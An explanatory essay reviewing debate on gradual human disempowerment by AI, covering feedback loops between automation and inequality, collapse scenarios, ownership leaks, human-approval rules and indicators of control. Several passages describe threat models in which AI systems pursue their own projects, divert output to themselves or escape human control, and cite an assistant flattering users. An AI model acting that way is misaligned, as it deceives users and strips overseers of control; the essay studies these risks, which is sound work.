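Wealth can buy weaker environmental rules. Researchers dispute how often the rich get the policies they want, but some cases are well documented. In 2009, the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions. Companies and other groups spent more than $700 million lobbying for and against it, and the Senate never voted on it. The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode used share prices to estimate what each company stood to gain or lose. They concluded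 in 2019 that lobbying had cut the bill's chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%, because the likely losers lobbied more effectively than the likely winners.

Political spending can also help protect environmental rules. In 2010, oil companies paid for much of the campaign for Proposition 23, which would have suspended California's climate law. Opponents, including the billionaire investor Tom Steyer, raised about three times as much, and voters rejected the proposal by about 62% to 38%.

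There is also good evidence that environmental shocks widen inequality. Noah Diffenbaugh and Marshall Burke estimated in 2019 that global warming had made the income gap between the world's richest and poorest countries about 25% larger. This figure depends on a model of how economies would have grown without the warming. Within the United States, Junia Howell and James Elliott followed families from 1999 to 2013 and estimated that in counties with $10 billion of disaster damage, white residents gained about $126,000 in wealth on average, while Black residents lost about $27,000.

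Some disasters have made incomes more equal. The Black Death killed so many workers that survivors in much of western Europe could demand higher wages. In a heavily automated economy, a plague might not have this effect, because employers could replace the workers who died with machines.

There is much less evidence that crises push governments to delegate decisions. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that visible emergencies use up the money and experts needed for prevention. Officials then see human deliberation as slow and expensive and hand more decisions to AI, leaving fewer people who could overrule it. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with safeguards such as a register for challenging AI decisions. These time spans follow from the model's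 assumptions, not from the records of real governments.

One real case supports the first part of this argument but not the last. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England's exam regulator used a statistical model to adjust the A-level grades that teachers had predicted. The model lowered almost 40% of them. Students protested, and the government abandoned the model's grades four days after publishing them. This was easy because it still had the teachers' grades. Crises can also lead governments to restrict software, as American regulators did after the 2010 flash crash.

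The direction of the remaining connection is the hardest to determine. Automation could weaken groups that press for regulation, such as unions, but unions have been on both sides of environmental disputes. The United Auto Workers helped pay for the first Earth Day in 1970, while the United Mine Workers opposed the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Automating the mines therefore weakened a group that opposed climate rules.

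Workers who lose out to machines can also remain politically active. Massimo Anelli and co-authors studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that those more exposed to industrial robots were more likely to support the radical right. Many radical-right parties oppose climate policies, so automation could weaken environmental rules by making voters angry, even if voters keep all their political power.

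None of this research tracks a loss through the full cycle, from automation to wealth to weaker environmental rules and back to more automation. Most of it is about oil companies, storms and factory robots rather than AI.

### When fixing one problem creates another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state influence one another whether or not the effects serve human interests. A government can tax a polluter, for example, but the polluter can pay for advertisements against the tax and support candidates who promise to abolish it, and the outcome depends on which side has more power. People can now use the state to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the state. If AI systems took over most of the work in all three, the same kinds of influence could spread damage from one to the others.

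Using one system to correct another can also shift the burden to the system doing the correcting. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, wages collapse and the government taxes the machines' owners to pay everyone an income. People escape poverty but depend on the state for nearly everything they buy. If they fall out with the government, they can't find another source of basic income as easily as a worker can look for another employer.

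Alaska is a mild example. It has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut, ruling that the dividend needs approval each year like other spending. In 2018 voters elected a governor who had promised full dividends, but legislators have mostly continued to pay less than the old formula would give. Most Alaskans could absorb the cut because the dividend is a small part of their income, but people who lived on such a payment could not.

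People who depend on the government can still influence it, as pensioners do. The burden shifts only to the extent that citizens lack other ways to influence the government, such as votes that officials have to respect.

### How further losses add up

A simple calculation shows why the strength of these connections matters so much. Suppose people lose some influence, and each loss causes a further loss that is g times as large. As a multiple of the first loss, the total is:

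1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g), if g is less than 1

| g | Total after 2 further rounds | Total after 20 further rounds | Total in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 21 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 3.3 | 64 | No limit |

If people first lost 5% of their influence, they would eventually lose about 7% in total if g were 0.3, half if g were 0.9, and all of it if g were 1 or more. But after two further rounds, it would be hard to tell a g of 0.9 from a g of 1.1.

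The three trends can feed one another only if a loss passes through several connections. Suppose that automation reduces people's wealth, that having less wealth reduces their political influence, and that having less influence leads to more automation. Then g is the product of these three effects. If each is 0.9, g is 0.73 and the total loss is 3.7 times the first loss. If one of them is 0.2 instead, g falls to 0.16 and the total to 1.2 times the first loss. A single weak connection can therefore prevent most of the further loss, unless losses also travel by other routes.

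Resistance lowers g, the ratio of each loss to the one before it. Suppose g would be 1.2 if nobody objected, but protests, lawsuits and elections prevent 40% of each further loss. Then g is 0.72, and the losses eventually add up to about 3.6 times the first one. If people could prevent only 10%, g would be 1.08 and the losses would keep growing. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large g is and whether people can keep resisting as they lose influence.

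*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes how resistance could fail. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens the ability to respond to it, as HIV destroys the immune system that fights it. The paper distinguishes three abilities a group can lose: understanding a problem, acting on it and working together against it. For example, a town might stop noticing that its river is getting dirtier, lose the money to clean it, or become too divided to agree on a plan.

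People may still have a lot of power when they can no longer contain the problem, so the point of no return typically comes well before they have lost everything. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt suspect that most threats to humanity's survival would work roughly like this, but admit they have no tight argument for it.

There is no agreed way to measure g for human influence as a whole, but *A systemic risk assessment methodological framework for the global polycrisis* notes that researchers have quantified some narrower feedback loops between the financial system and the rest of the economy. For instance, when banks stop lending, firms fail and can't repay their loans, which weakens the banks further.

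### How a weakened society could collapse

In Kasirzadeh's account, a shock can bring down a society that small losses have weakened, even before those losses are complete. The shock begins in one place, such as a faulty AI model that other systems rely on. It spreads to connected systems and grows as they react to one another. Eventually they pass a threshold beyond which they can't recover.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and faked news has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments are too busy with problems at home to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger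 wars.

The scenario is a thought experiment, so its figures are not forecasts. The environment plays little part in it. Kasirzadeh lists energy use among AI's social risks, but she discusses climate change mainly as another danger that builds up from many small contributions. A failed harvest could perhaps trigger a collapse, just as a cyberattack could, though she doesn't develop that case.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, citing how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But the pandemic is also evidence of resilience. The world economy shrank by about 3% in 2020 and had more than recovered by the end of 2021, partly because the same connections let companies and governments distribute vaccines.

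Another objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions and predict their combined effect. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would monitor different sectors and share warnings, much as financial regulators watch for risks that could spread between banks. She also calls for simulations to test the idea, because researchers don't yet know which warning signs would show that a threshold was near.

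Researchers who study a "polycrisis", in which several crises interact, face the same difficulty. Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Global polycrisis*, say that a crisis begins when a sudden event combines with slow-building stress. They identify three ways in which crises in different systems can become linked:

- **Common stresses:** One cause strains several systems at once.
- **Domino effects:** A crisis in one system sets off a crisis in another.
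- **Feedback between systems:** The effects return to the system where they started and make its crisis worse.

Only feedback produces the kind of growth in the table above, but problems can also get worse together because they share a cause. For example, data centres could raise a town's electricity prices while the software running in them replaces local office workers. Solving either problem would do little for the other. Some apparent feedback between automation, inequality and environmental damage may also come from shared causes.

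According to Lawrence and colleagues, some critics of the word "polycrisis" object that it hides the capitalist interests at the root of the world's problems, and others say that intersecting crises are nothing new. *Dissecting the Polycrisis, Charting the Conceptual Terrain of Enquiry* (Bieler, 2026) distinguishes fundamental crises from those that are only their visible results. If competition for profit drives both automation and pollution, for example, regulating that competition could be more useful than breaking the links between the two.

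The Beijer Institute's *Mapping the dynamics of the polycrisis* (2025) describes research on sudden shocks in 175 countries from 1970 to 2019. Shocks linked to climate, technology and conflict often coincided, according to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *The dynamics of polycrisis* (2025). Disaster researchers usually use "technological" for industrial and transport accidents, so this pattern is weak evidence about AI. It also doesn't show that one shock caused another, since a country with weak infrastructure may be more vulnerable to both floods and explosions.

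### Would people fight back?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh count only the feedback that makes things worse. He thinks they treat the public as onlookers and so leave out the resistance that would lower g.

People act on what they believe, whether or not it is true. Customers who think a sound bank is about to fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fear of AI could similarly lead to strikes, bans and new political movements long before AI had replaced most workers. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which such reactions become strong enough to redirect AI's development. Predicting that AI will take over could therefore help prevent it from doing so.

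Jedlička expects conflict between people who lose from AI and people whose jobs or fortunes depend on it. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union's worker protections could soften the effect of job losses, while China's government can control both the technology and what the public hears about it. "Global and permanent" disempowerment would require people to lose control under all these political systems.

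Competition between countries could reduce these differences, as in Critch's story, where strict countries relax their rules after firms move abroad. But a country can keep its strict rules if its voters will accept slower growth.

Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair to Kasirzadeh, whose diagram of accumulating risk zigzags to allow for local recoveries. Kasirzadeh also says researchers still need to find out when damping feedback stops working. She describes resistance backfiring when citizens object to surveillance and their government responds with more of it, in which case protest would raise g.

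Past resistance to machines had mixed results. Jedlička cites the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots from 1830. The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, made machine-breaking punishable by death, and largely ended the revolt. Historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the Swing Riots more successful, because threshing machines did not return on the same scale for years.

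Jedlička grants that today's protests are too small to stop AI from spreading. He also accepts that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that a failed revolt might strengthen those in power.

Automation might also make resistance less effective. In 2023, Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won a contract that prevents studios from crediting AI as a writer or forcing writers to use it. They had leverage because the studios needed their scripts. If software could write scripts that audiences liked as much, a strike would do the studios little harm. A revolt would face a similar problem if the government no longer needed human soldiers to put it down.

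So Jedlička makes a good case that a smooth, unopposed decline is unlikely, but he does not show that the opposition would win. That depends partly on whether people act while they still have enough power.

### Data centres as a test

Opposition to data centres is a useful test because it doesn't depend on workers being hard to replace. Residents can vote out councillors, challenge permits in court or refuse to sell land, even if the company doesn't need any of them as employees.

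Local opponents of data centres have already had some success. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American data-centre projects blocked and $46 billion delayed amid local opposition between May 2024 and March 2025. Problems with money and power supply also delay projects, so opposition may not have caused every delay. Some of the delayed or blocked projects may still be built, later or elsewhere. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large data centre after residents protested about its use of water and electricity. The developer then pursued the project outside the city's control, with a design that needed less water.

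Texas took a broader step in August 2026, when it paused grid approvals for data centres. This shows that even a state known for welcoming industry can slow the physical expansion of AI. A Texas law passed in 2025 lets the grid operator cut off very large new electricity users in an emergency. But approvals can resume after a pause, and concern about power shortages can lead to a pause even without public opposition. A pause also leaves existing data centres running and doesn't change how companies use AI or who receives the profits.

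A longer wait for a grid connection could add to pollution by giving developers more reason to burn gas on site. Residents who win a dispute over the grid could end up living beside a power station unless the authorities also restrict on-site generation.

These disputes show that people can resist automation without going on strike, though their governments still depend on their taxes and work.

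## Could owners, AI advisers and governments keep control?

Residents who block a data centre use powers they already have. If machines did nearly all the work, people would need some other lasting way to change decisions they disliked. Critics of the disempowerment argument think people could keep control by owning the machines, getting advice from trustworthy AI, or having governments limit what machines may do.

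### Owning the machines

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose their wages without losing their income. If AI systems earn nothing, everything they produce goes to their owners, who are people. If AI systems did earn wages, those wages might stay close to the cost of running the systems, because companies could keep making more copies of them to compete for the work. If the wages were higher than that, governments could tax them at more than 50% and give people the money. Owners could also have capable AI invest for them, much as venture capitalists do now.

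Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, replied in the comments that this amounts to relying on index funds and taxes. An index fund buys shares in every company on a list, but when technology changes quickly, much of the growth happens in companies that are not on the list yet. Another participant noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time. Trammell and Patel pointed out that the sultan of Oman could buy into xAI directly, but an American with an ordinary retirement account could not.

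Another commenter replied that the same laws exclude AI systems at least as firmly. Restrictions on investing therefore favor rich people over everyone else, without giving machines an advantage over people.

Kulveit also argued that property and taxes both depend on a state that enforces them. Davidson asked why that would matter more than it does today. The answer was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living. If everyone lived off capital, everyone would be in the position of a pensioner, who may starve if she loses her pension.

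Money collected in someone's name can also end up outside that person's control. Kulveit's example is Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which descends from offices that collected duties for medieval kings. Those kings could influence the duties and spend the proceeds, but today's king can do neither. A commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed after fighting Parliament, and James II was deposed. On this reading, the history of the monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual loss of control.

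### How ownership could leak away

Beren Millidge's *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) compares people living off AI to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, yet industrialists overtook them.

Millidge thinks this happened partly because factories and railways were new kinds of capital that grew much faster than farmland. Many industrialists started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in. Landlords also couldn't charge a factory owner the full value of a site because they didn't know what it was worth to him, so he kept some of the gain.

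Even small leaks add up. If existing owners lose a fraction ℓ of their share in each round of investment, their share after n rounds is (1 − ℓ)ⁿ:

| Lost in each round | Share left after 20 rounds | Rounds until half is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 69 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |
| 50% | About a millionth | 1 |

Millidge believes existing owners probably capture less than half of new value even today. Fast growth would also shorten each round. He still expects most people to live better during this period than they do now, because a small share of a vast economy can be a lot of money.

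A tax could stop the decline. Suppose that in every round AI systems gain a tenth of people's share, but the government takes a fifth of what AI systems own and gives it to people. People's share then settles at two-thirds, where the two flows are equal.

The calculation assumes that AI systems can keep what they gain. In the Industrial Revolution, the newcomers were people, who could own property and had their own plans for it. Christiano, in *Machine intelligence and capital*, observes that whoever produces a machine can usually own and control it, which is not true of a worker. A LessWrong commenter on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* similarly argues that if AI served its owners faithfully, it would be as if aristocrats with half the capital also had half the industrialists and half the workers devoted to making them richer.

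Millidge also argues that even if people own everything, they might lose practical control long before they lose any shares. Shareholders know far less about a company than its managers do, and someone with shares in a thousand companies has little reason to study any of them. AI managers could also work faster than shareholders could follow.

### What happened to Britain's aristocrats

British history supports only part of Millidge's comparison. According to a textbook published by Macmillan, a few thousand families still owned more than half of Britain's cultivated land in the mid-nineteenth century, and landowners dominated Parliament for most of that century. A London Review of Books review of David Cannadine's *The Decline and Fall of the British Aristocracy* puts the peak of the aristocracy's wealth and power in 1870, when Britain had been industrialising for about a century.

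Matthew Bond and Julien Morton traced the later decline in aristocratic wealth through probate records, which value what people owned at death. In *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), they found that hereditary peers did not become poorer during the farming depression of the late nineteenth century, and that serious decline began only with the Second World War. *A reconsideration of the economic decline of the British aristocracy 1858–2018* (2024), also by Bond and Morton, dates the start to just after the First World War. In the earlier paper, they found that rich businessmen with new titles raised the average between the wars, which helps to explain the difference.

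The Conversation's *The British aristocracy* reports that peers' average wealth fell from over £20 million in today's money to about £5 million. Their average wealth returned to Victorian levels after the 1980s, but the rest of the country had become much richer by then. The records leave out land held in family trusts, so many peers were richer than the figures show.

Landowners were better at moving their money than Millidge's account implies. In *The wealth of the English landed gentry, 1870-1935*, Rothery (2007) found that gentry in Devon, Hertfordshire and Lincolnshire kept their wealth through the farming depression by investing outside agriculture. Bond and Morton found no link between peers' wealth and the price of farmland.

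Peers instead lost ground along with other rich people, while Britain fought two world wars and raised its top rate of inheritance tax from 8% in 1894 to 65% by 1941. Parliament also curbed the powers of the House of Lords in 1911, and new parties were competing for workers' votes. As Millidge says, owning capital did not guarantee political power. But the people who gained power were voters, whose work and military service the state needed, so this is a warning to owners rather than an example of people in general losing control.

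Some participants in the LessWrong discussion were reassured that the nobility's heirs are still rich. Others replied that this counts only the survivors. Eighteenth-century Europe had perhaps 3 to 4 million nobles, and many families lost their estates, and sometimes their lives, in the French and Russian revolutions.

### Control by a few people, or by nobody

Davidson accepts that automation could leave most people powerless, but his main objection is that somebody would still be in charge. He asks why the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves, especially if their own AI could warn them. He guesses that everyone losing control while AI still follows instructions is a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disobedient AI.

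One *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied that leaders might knowingly accept a bad bargain. A ruler could choose to be rich and powerful for a hundred years and let his AI act without restriction afterwards. Each leader who accepts such a deal gains an advantage now, which pressures the others to do the same. Leaders who would all gain from cooperating might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

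Davidson tried to construct a convincing version of the story, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete and people gradually come to believe that AI deserves to pursue its own projects. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use AI systems that divert more than 99% of what they produce to their own ends. He found the story coherent and more convincing than he had expected, but still unlikely. He noted that radical cultural changes often happen because older generations die, and he expects people to live much longer.

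For someone who owns nothing, it may make little difference which of them is right. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a later essay on Scott Alexander's new blog, Astral Codex Ten, discusses the prediction that equally good AI advisers would earn everyone the same return. If wealth grew a hundredfold, a family with $500,000 would have $50 million and a family with $500 would have $50,000. The first family would still be a thousand times richer than the second, a family with nothing would still have nothing, and neither of the poorer families could catch up by working.

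The difference matters more for what could happen next. If a few people remain in control, others can try to persuade them, and their heirs may be more generous. If nobody remains in control, nobody can reverse the decision. Making AI more obedient to its owners helps prevent a complete loss of human control, but it could make control by a few people more likely.

### Would a faithful AI adviser warn people?

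Suppose a shareholder asks her AI whether a proposed change would leave her with no say in the company. Critics who debated *Gradual Disempowerment* online think a capable and faithful system would warn her and she would vote against the change. Ministers and company directors could ask the same question. The critics find it hard to believe that powerful people would never ask or would ignore the answer.

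They also doubt that this requires everybody to cooperate. If a ruthless group finds a good way to gain power, other people's AI systems can copy it on their behalf, so each person should keep roughly the same share of power.

A defender of the paper answered by imagining two competing teams. The first tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second does the same but insists that its human members stay in charge. He expected the first team to win, with no person in charge of it. The critics saw no reason for the second team to fall far behind, since its AI could compete just as hard and let people decide only how the winnings are finally used.

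One critic estimated how much caution might reduce a company's chance of winning a race to build advanced AI. In the critic's example, a careful company with one rival is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, so it has a 50% chance of winning if it doesn't pause. If it stops for a month to make its AI trustworthy, its chance falls to one in three, because it wins only if it started more than a month ahead. If the month's work succeeds half the time, its chance of winning with trustworthy AI is one in six.

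The critic regards this as a disadvantage that the company faces only once. If it had to win two such races in a row, its chance would be one in 36. Much of the disagreement about competition is about whether caution puts a company at a disadvantage once or with every new generation of AI.

Keeping people alive should not be a serious handicap by itself. The same critic estimated that feeding everyone would cost about 1% of the world's output. An opponent replied that living as comfortably as people do now takes nearly all of today's output. That share would also fall to about 1% if output grew a hundredfold, but it would be a heavy burden until then.

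Good advice can fail when many people must act on it. If half the governments in an arms race let their AI negotiate a treaty and the other half refuse, the race continues. Some people may also not want the advice. If someone prefers not to question her beliefs, an AI that fully respects this preference might never tell her that she is losing control.

The companies that make AI advisers have their own interests. In Davidson's story, developers stop selling AI that is truthful on certain subjects because it makes the developers look bad and customers prefer to be flattered. Another participant in the debate imagined an adviser that confirms the user is losing power and says the government needs massive reform, but then says it can't help with anything that might destabilise the government and offers advice on mental health.

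An incident in April 2025 gives some support to the worry about flattery. OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that praised users' bad ideas, then withdrew it within days. The company later said that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. A biased forecast about politics in twenty years would be much harder to notice than this flattery, which users could see in their own conversations. Davidson thinks developers will need AI to be truthful wherever customers can check it, and that this truthfulness may carry over to other subjects.

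### What "aligned" means

Part of this dispute is about the word "aligned". Researchers call AI aligned when it does what somebody wants, but they don't always have the same person or group in mind. The table gives plausible responses from four systems, each of which could be called aligned, to a ministry's plan to replace its last human officials with software.

| What the AI is faithful to | What it might do |
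|---|---|
| The ministry | Carry out the plan efficiently |
| The company that built it | Help within the company's rules and avoid politics |
| One citizen | Warn her if she would object, and help her to oppose the plan |
| What people would want if they knew more and thought for longer | Warn people who have not asked |

Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment can happen even if AI does what its developers want and settles conflicts between their wishes reasonably well, though he accepts that it would not happen if AI carried out what humanity would want on reflection. He also expects governments' AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with officials approving whatever the systems propose. Making those systems loyal to a president instead could turn a republic into a dictatorship.

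Davidson is much less worried, even under the first of those two meanings. He asks why officials would not foresee the problem and change the software's goals, and why software loyal to a state would not pursue the state's official aim of protecting its people. He also doubts that AI could stay slightly misaligned for long, because companies could set millions of AI researchers to work on the flaw.

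Even with a clearer definition, people would still disagree about whether powerful systems will mostly serve institutions or individuals, and whether individuals will ask the right questions. Today's assistants are closest to the second row, because they mostly follow rules written by the companies that sell them.

### Requiring human approval

Governments could require a person to approve important decisions. Millidge favours such rules, or at least rules that keep systems open to human inspection, because they would remove a commercial reason to build AI that acts alone for long periods. But requiring approval protects human control only if the person giving it can recognise a bad decision.

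People often trust a machine's advice too much, which psychologists call automation bias. In 1999, Linda Skitka and co-authors gave students a simulated flying task. Students without a computer aid noticed 97% of a set of problems, while those with an aid that failed to report these problems noticed only 59%.

Experts make the same mistake. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The researchers had made some of the suggestions wrong.

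| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Overseers do better when they have information that the software lacks. Maria De-Arteaga and co-authors studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, partly because they could see the family's records and hear what callers said.

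Human approval can also make decisions worse. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. As AI improves, a government may therefore have to accept some extra mistakes so that people can still overrule the AI.

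Firms would bear the cost of human review first and pass some of it on to customers. If a lender makes 10,000 decisions a day and each takes three minutes to check, it needs about 63 full-time reviewers. If its software is wrong once in 1,000 decisions, each reviewer will see an error about every six working days. It is hard to stay alert for errors that rare. Airports deal with a similar problem by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, and a regulator could test reviewers with fake errors in the same way.

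The easiest way to evade a rule requiring human approval is to approve everything. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used software to help reject more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. European data protection law restricts decisions made solely by machines, so a company might argue that the law doesn't apply because a person makes the final choice. The EU's highest court narrowed that loophole in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

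A country acting alone can require a person to approve decisions about its own residents, such as loans and welfare payments. This would be harder in industries that compete abroad, because foreign rivals would not have to wait for approval. Where decisions take a fraction of a second, people can only set the rules in advance, as exchanges do with trading halts.

### Taxing the use of AI

Irwin and his co-authors propose a charge on AI use, which they call a token tax. A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, and AI companies commonly charge by the token. Taxing use rather than profits would make it matter less where a company reports its profits.

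Suppose a firm spends $60,000 a year on an employee, of which $18,000 goes to the government in taxes. It then replaces her with AI that costs $6,000 a year. A 10% token tax would raise only $600. To recover $18,000, the rate would have to be 300%, and the firm would still save $36,000. So even a very high tax might not stop firms from replacing people, and a low one would not make up for the lost revenue. The government could recover some of that revenue by taxing the firm's higher profits or whatever its customers buy with the money they save.

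A fixed charge per token makes up a larger share of what customers pay as prices fall. A charge of $1 per million tokens adds 10% to a price of $10 but doubles a price of $1. A percentage charge avoids this, but it raises less money from each token as prices fall.

Much of the tax would fall on users, including people whose jobs AI doesn't threaten, such as students who use it as a tutor. A government could exempt small users. Large firms could avoid the tax by running freely available models on their own computers, unless the government also taxed computing. They could also use AI abroad and import the finished design or report.

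A single country can tax AI services sold to its residents even if the seller is foreign. Since 2003, the EU has required foreign companies to charge value-added tax on digital services sold to its consumers. Taxing AI that foreign companies use to make other products would be harder, and domestic companies that paid the tax would be at a disadvantage.

### Public ownership

A government could also buy shares and pay its citizens from the returns. A fund that spends 4% of its value each year would need $250,000 per person to pay every American $10,000 a year. That is about $85 trillion, roughly half of everything American households own. Norway's fund has already reached $250,000 per citizen, but it took decades of oil money and serves only about 5.6 million people.

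A government without oil could require companies to give the fund new shares. If each company increased its share count by 1% every year and gave the new shares to the fund, the public would own about 18% of each company after 20 years. Existing owners would pay for this, because each of their shares would be a smaller part of the company.

Owners would probably resist the rule. In the 1970s, the Swedish economist Rudolf Meidner proposed that companies issue shares to funds controlled by workers' unions. Business owners campaigned against the idea, and about 75,000 people marched in protest in Stockholm in 1983. Parliament passed a much weaker version that year, and a new government abolished the funds in the early 1990s. Companies could also avoid the rule by moving abroad, or by staying private if it covered only listed shares.

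A country can set up a fund by itself, and the fund can buy shares in foreign AI companies even if the country has none of its own. Norway's fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. But like Kulveit's index funds, it generally can't invest in private companies, because Norway's government decided in 2024 not to allow it.

A single national fund would also give great power to whoever ran it. Davidson suggests individual accounts instead. The government would use taxes on AI to give everyone some money, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. People would have an income that did not depend on a new political decision every year. But a later government could still change the rules. In 2014, Poland's government took over about half the assets in private pension funds in exchange for a promise of state pensions.

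### Preventing AI from owning assets

Limits on AI ownership would directly address the leak Millidge describes. He wants to prevent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and fund themselves. He would still allow AI that carries out limited tasks for people, and he thinks companies have little direct reason to build anything more independent. Some participants in the LessWrong discussion disagreed, arguing that a worker who can pursue a goal for years is usually more valuable than one who can't. Davidson wants a person to ultimately own any company run by AI, unless there is strong evidence that the AI is trustworthy.

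Society would give up little by adopting such limits now, since AI systems can't legally own property and few businesses depend on changing that. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Society would give up more if companies run entirely by AI turned out to be more productive. The limits could also harm the AI systems themselves. One participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that sophisticated AI may deserve a share of the future, much as human children do, and that people should not assume its gains are a loss.

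Laws about ownership do not always determine who is in control. A person could own every share in a company but simply approve whatever its software proposed. Software can also control digital money without a legal right to it, because anyone or anything with the password can spend it. In 2024, the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot with an account on the social network X, though its developer managed the money.

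A ban in one country would not stop another from registering companies run by AI. The Marshall Islands already offers legal status to organisations that run partly on software and are owned through digital tokens. Even if the Marshall Islands kept its law, a large country could forbid its own banks to open accounts for any company that cannot name a human owner, as many countries already do to prevent money laundering. The company could still trade elsewhere or use digital currencies, but would find it much harder to buy land, electricity or computer chips in that country.

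## What do measurements of human control show so far?

A government that wants to limit AI's power in time needs to know how much control people have already lost. Statisticians can measure jobs and output, but control depends on what people could do if they tried. If a company's managers accept every recommendation from their software, they may have lost the ability to refuse, or the recommendations may be good. The company's records would look the same in both cases unless a manager tried to reject a recommendation.

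Kulveit and colleagues point out another difficulty, which is that many social systems have no external reference point for judging how well they serve people. For example, a survey might show that citizens approve of their government, but that would be hard to interpret if the government's own software had written most of the news they read. They still think indicators are worth developing, and propose these:

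| Area | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | Labour share; AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital; share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; how much AI systems spend without supervision; division of wealth between AI-heavy and human-centred industries |
| Culture | Share of popular content that AI creates; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are; AI's ability to move people emotionally, persuade them or invent ideologies |
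| State | Complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security forces; how well voting and other democratic methods still change outcomes |

Statistical agencies already publish the labour share, but they have no agreed method for measuring most other indicators of human control. Even deciding what to count is hard. If software picks a company to buy, works out the price and drafts the contract, and the board approves the deal in ten minutes, it is unclear who made the decision. Some indicators could also change for reasons unrelated to AI. Laws, for example, were getting longer well before anyone used AI to write them.

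Kulveit and colleagues also want researchers to track how influence passes from one area to another, for instance through AI's part in lobbying. They leave open how to distinguish AI that adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence, and how much influence people can lose before the damage becomes critical.

### Counting the groups that can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American policy research organisation RAND, offer a more precise approach in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups reach decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking the distribution of decisive coalitions, the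 size of the minimal ones, and the mix of people and AI systems in them.

In a committee of five that decides by majority vote, any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are ten such coalitions.

| Members | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AIs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AIs | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 people, 3 AIs | 0 | 9 | 1 |
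| 1 person, 4 AIs | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 AIs | 0 | 0 | 10 |

When three people and two AIs vote, the people can decide anything by themselves, and the AIs need at least one person's vote. Replacing one more person with an AI lowers the average number of people in a minimal coalition (a group with just enough votes to decide) only from 1.8 to 1.2, but the three AIs can then decide anything by themselves, and the two people can decide nothing without an AI's vote.

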